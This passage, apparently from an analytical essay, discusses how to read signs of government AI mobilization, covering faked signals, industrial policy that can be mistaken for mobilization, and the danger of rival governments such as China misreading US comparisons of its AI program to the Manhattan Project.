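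A government can fake signs of mobilization as well as hide them. Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, suspected that Britain had planted his spies' reports on the atomic bomb, and Khrushchev's boasts helped create the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Evidence that would be expensive to fake, such as a large diversion of chips from paying customers, deserves more trust than documents or speeches.

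### False alarms from industrial policy

Governments now support AI so heavily that ordinary policy can resemble mobilization. Even a change of vocabulary can mislead. A foreign analyst counting the phrase "super intelligence" in federal documents would have seen a surge in October, although Trump's September order had changed only the terminology.

The Super Intelligence Force could also be mistaken for a sign of mobilization, since its name suggests a project to build superintelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and a secret weapons program would be unlikely to start that way. Government stakes in AI companies could be misread too, even if officials only wanted a share of the profits.

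Rival governments are also watching for these signs, and a misreading by them could do more harm than one by an American forecaster, who may only lose a bet. The headline on 虎嗅网 called Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age, repeating the White House's own comparison. An adviser in Beijing who took that comparison literally could use it to argue for a Chinese AGI project, even though the United States had not started one.
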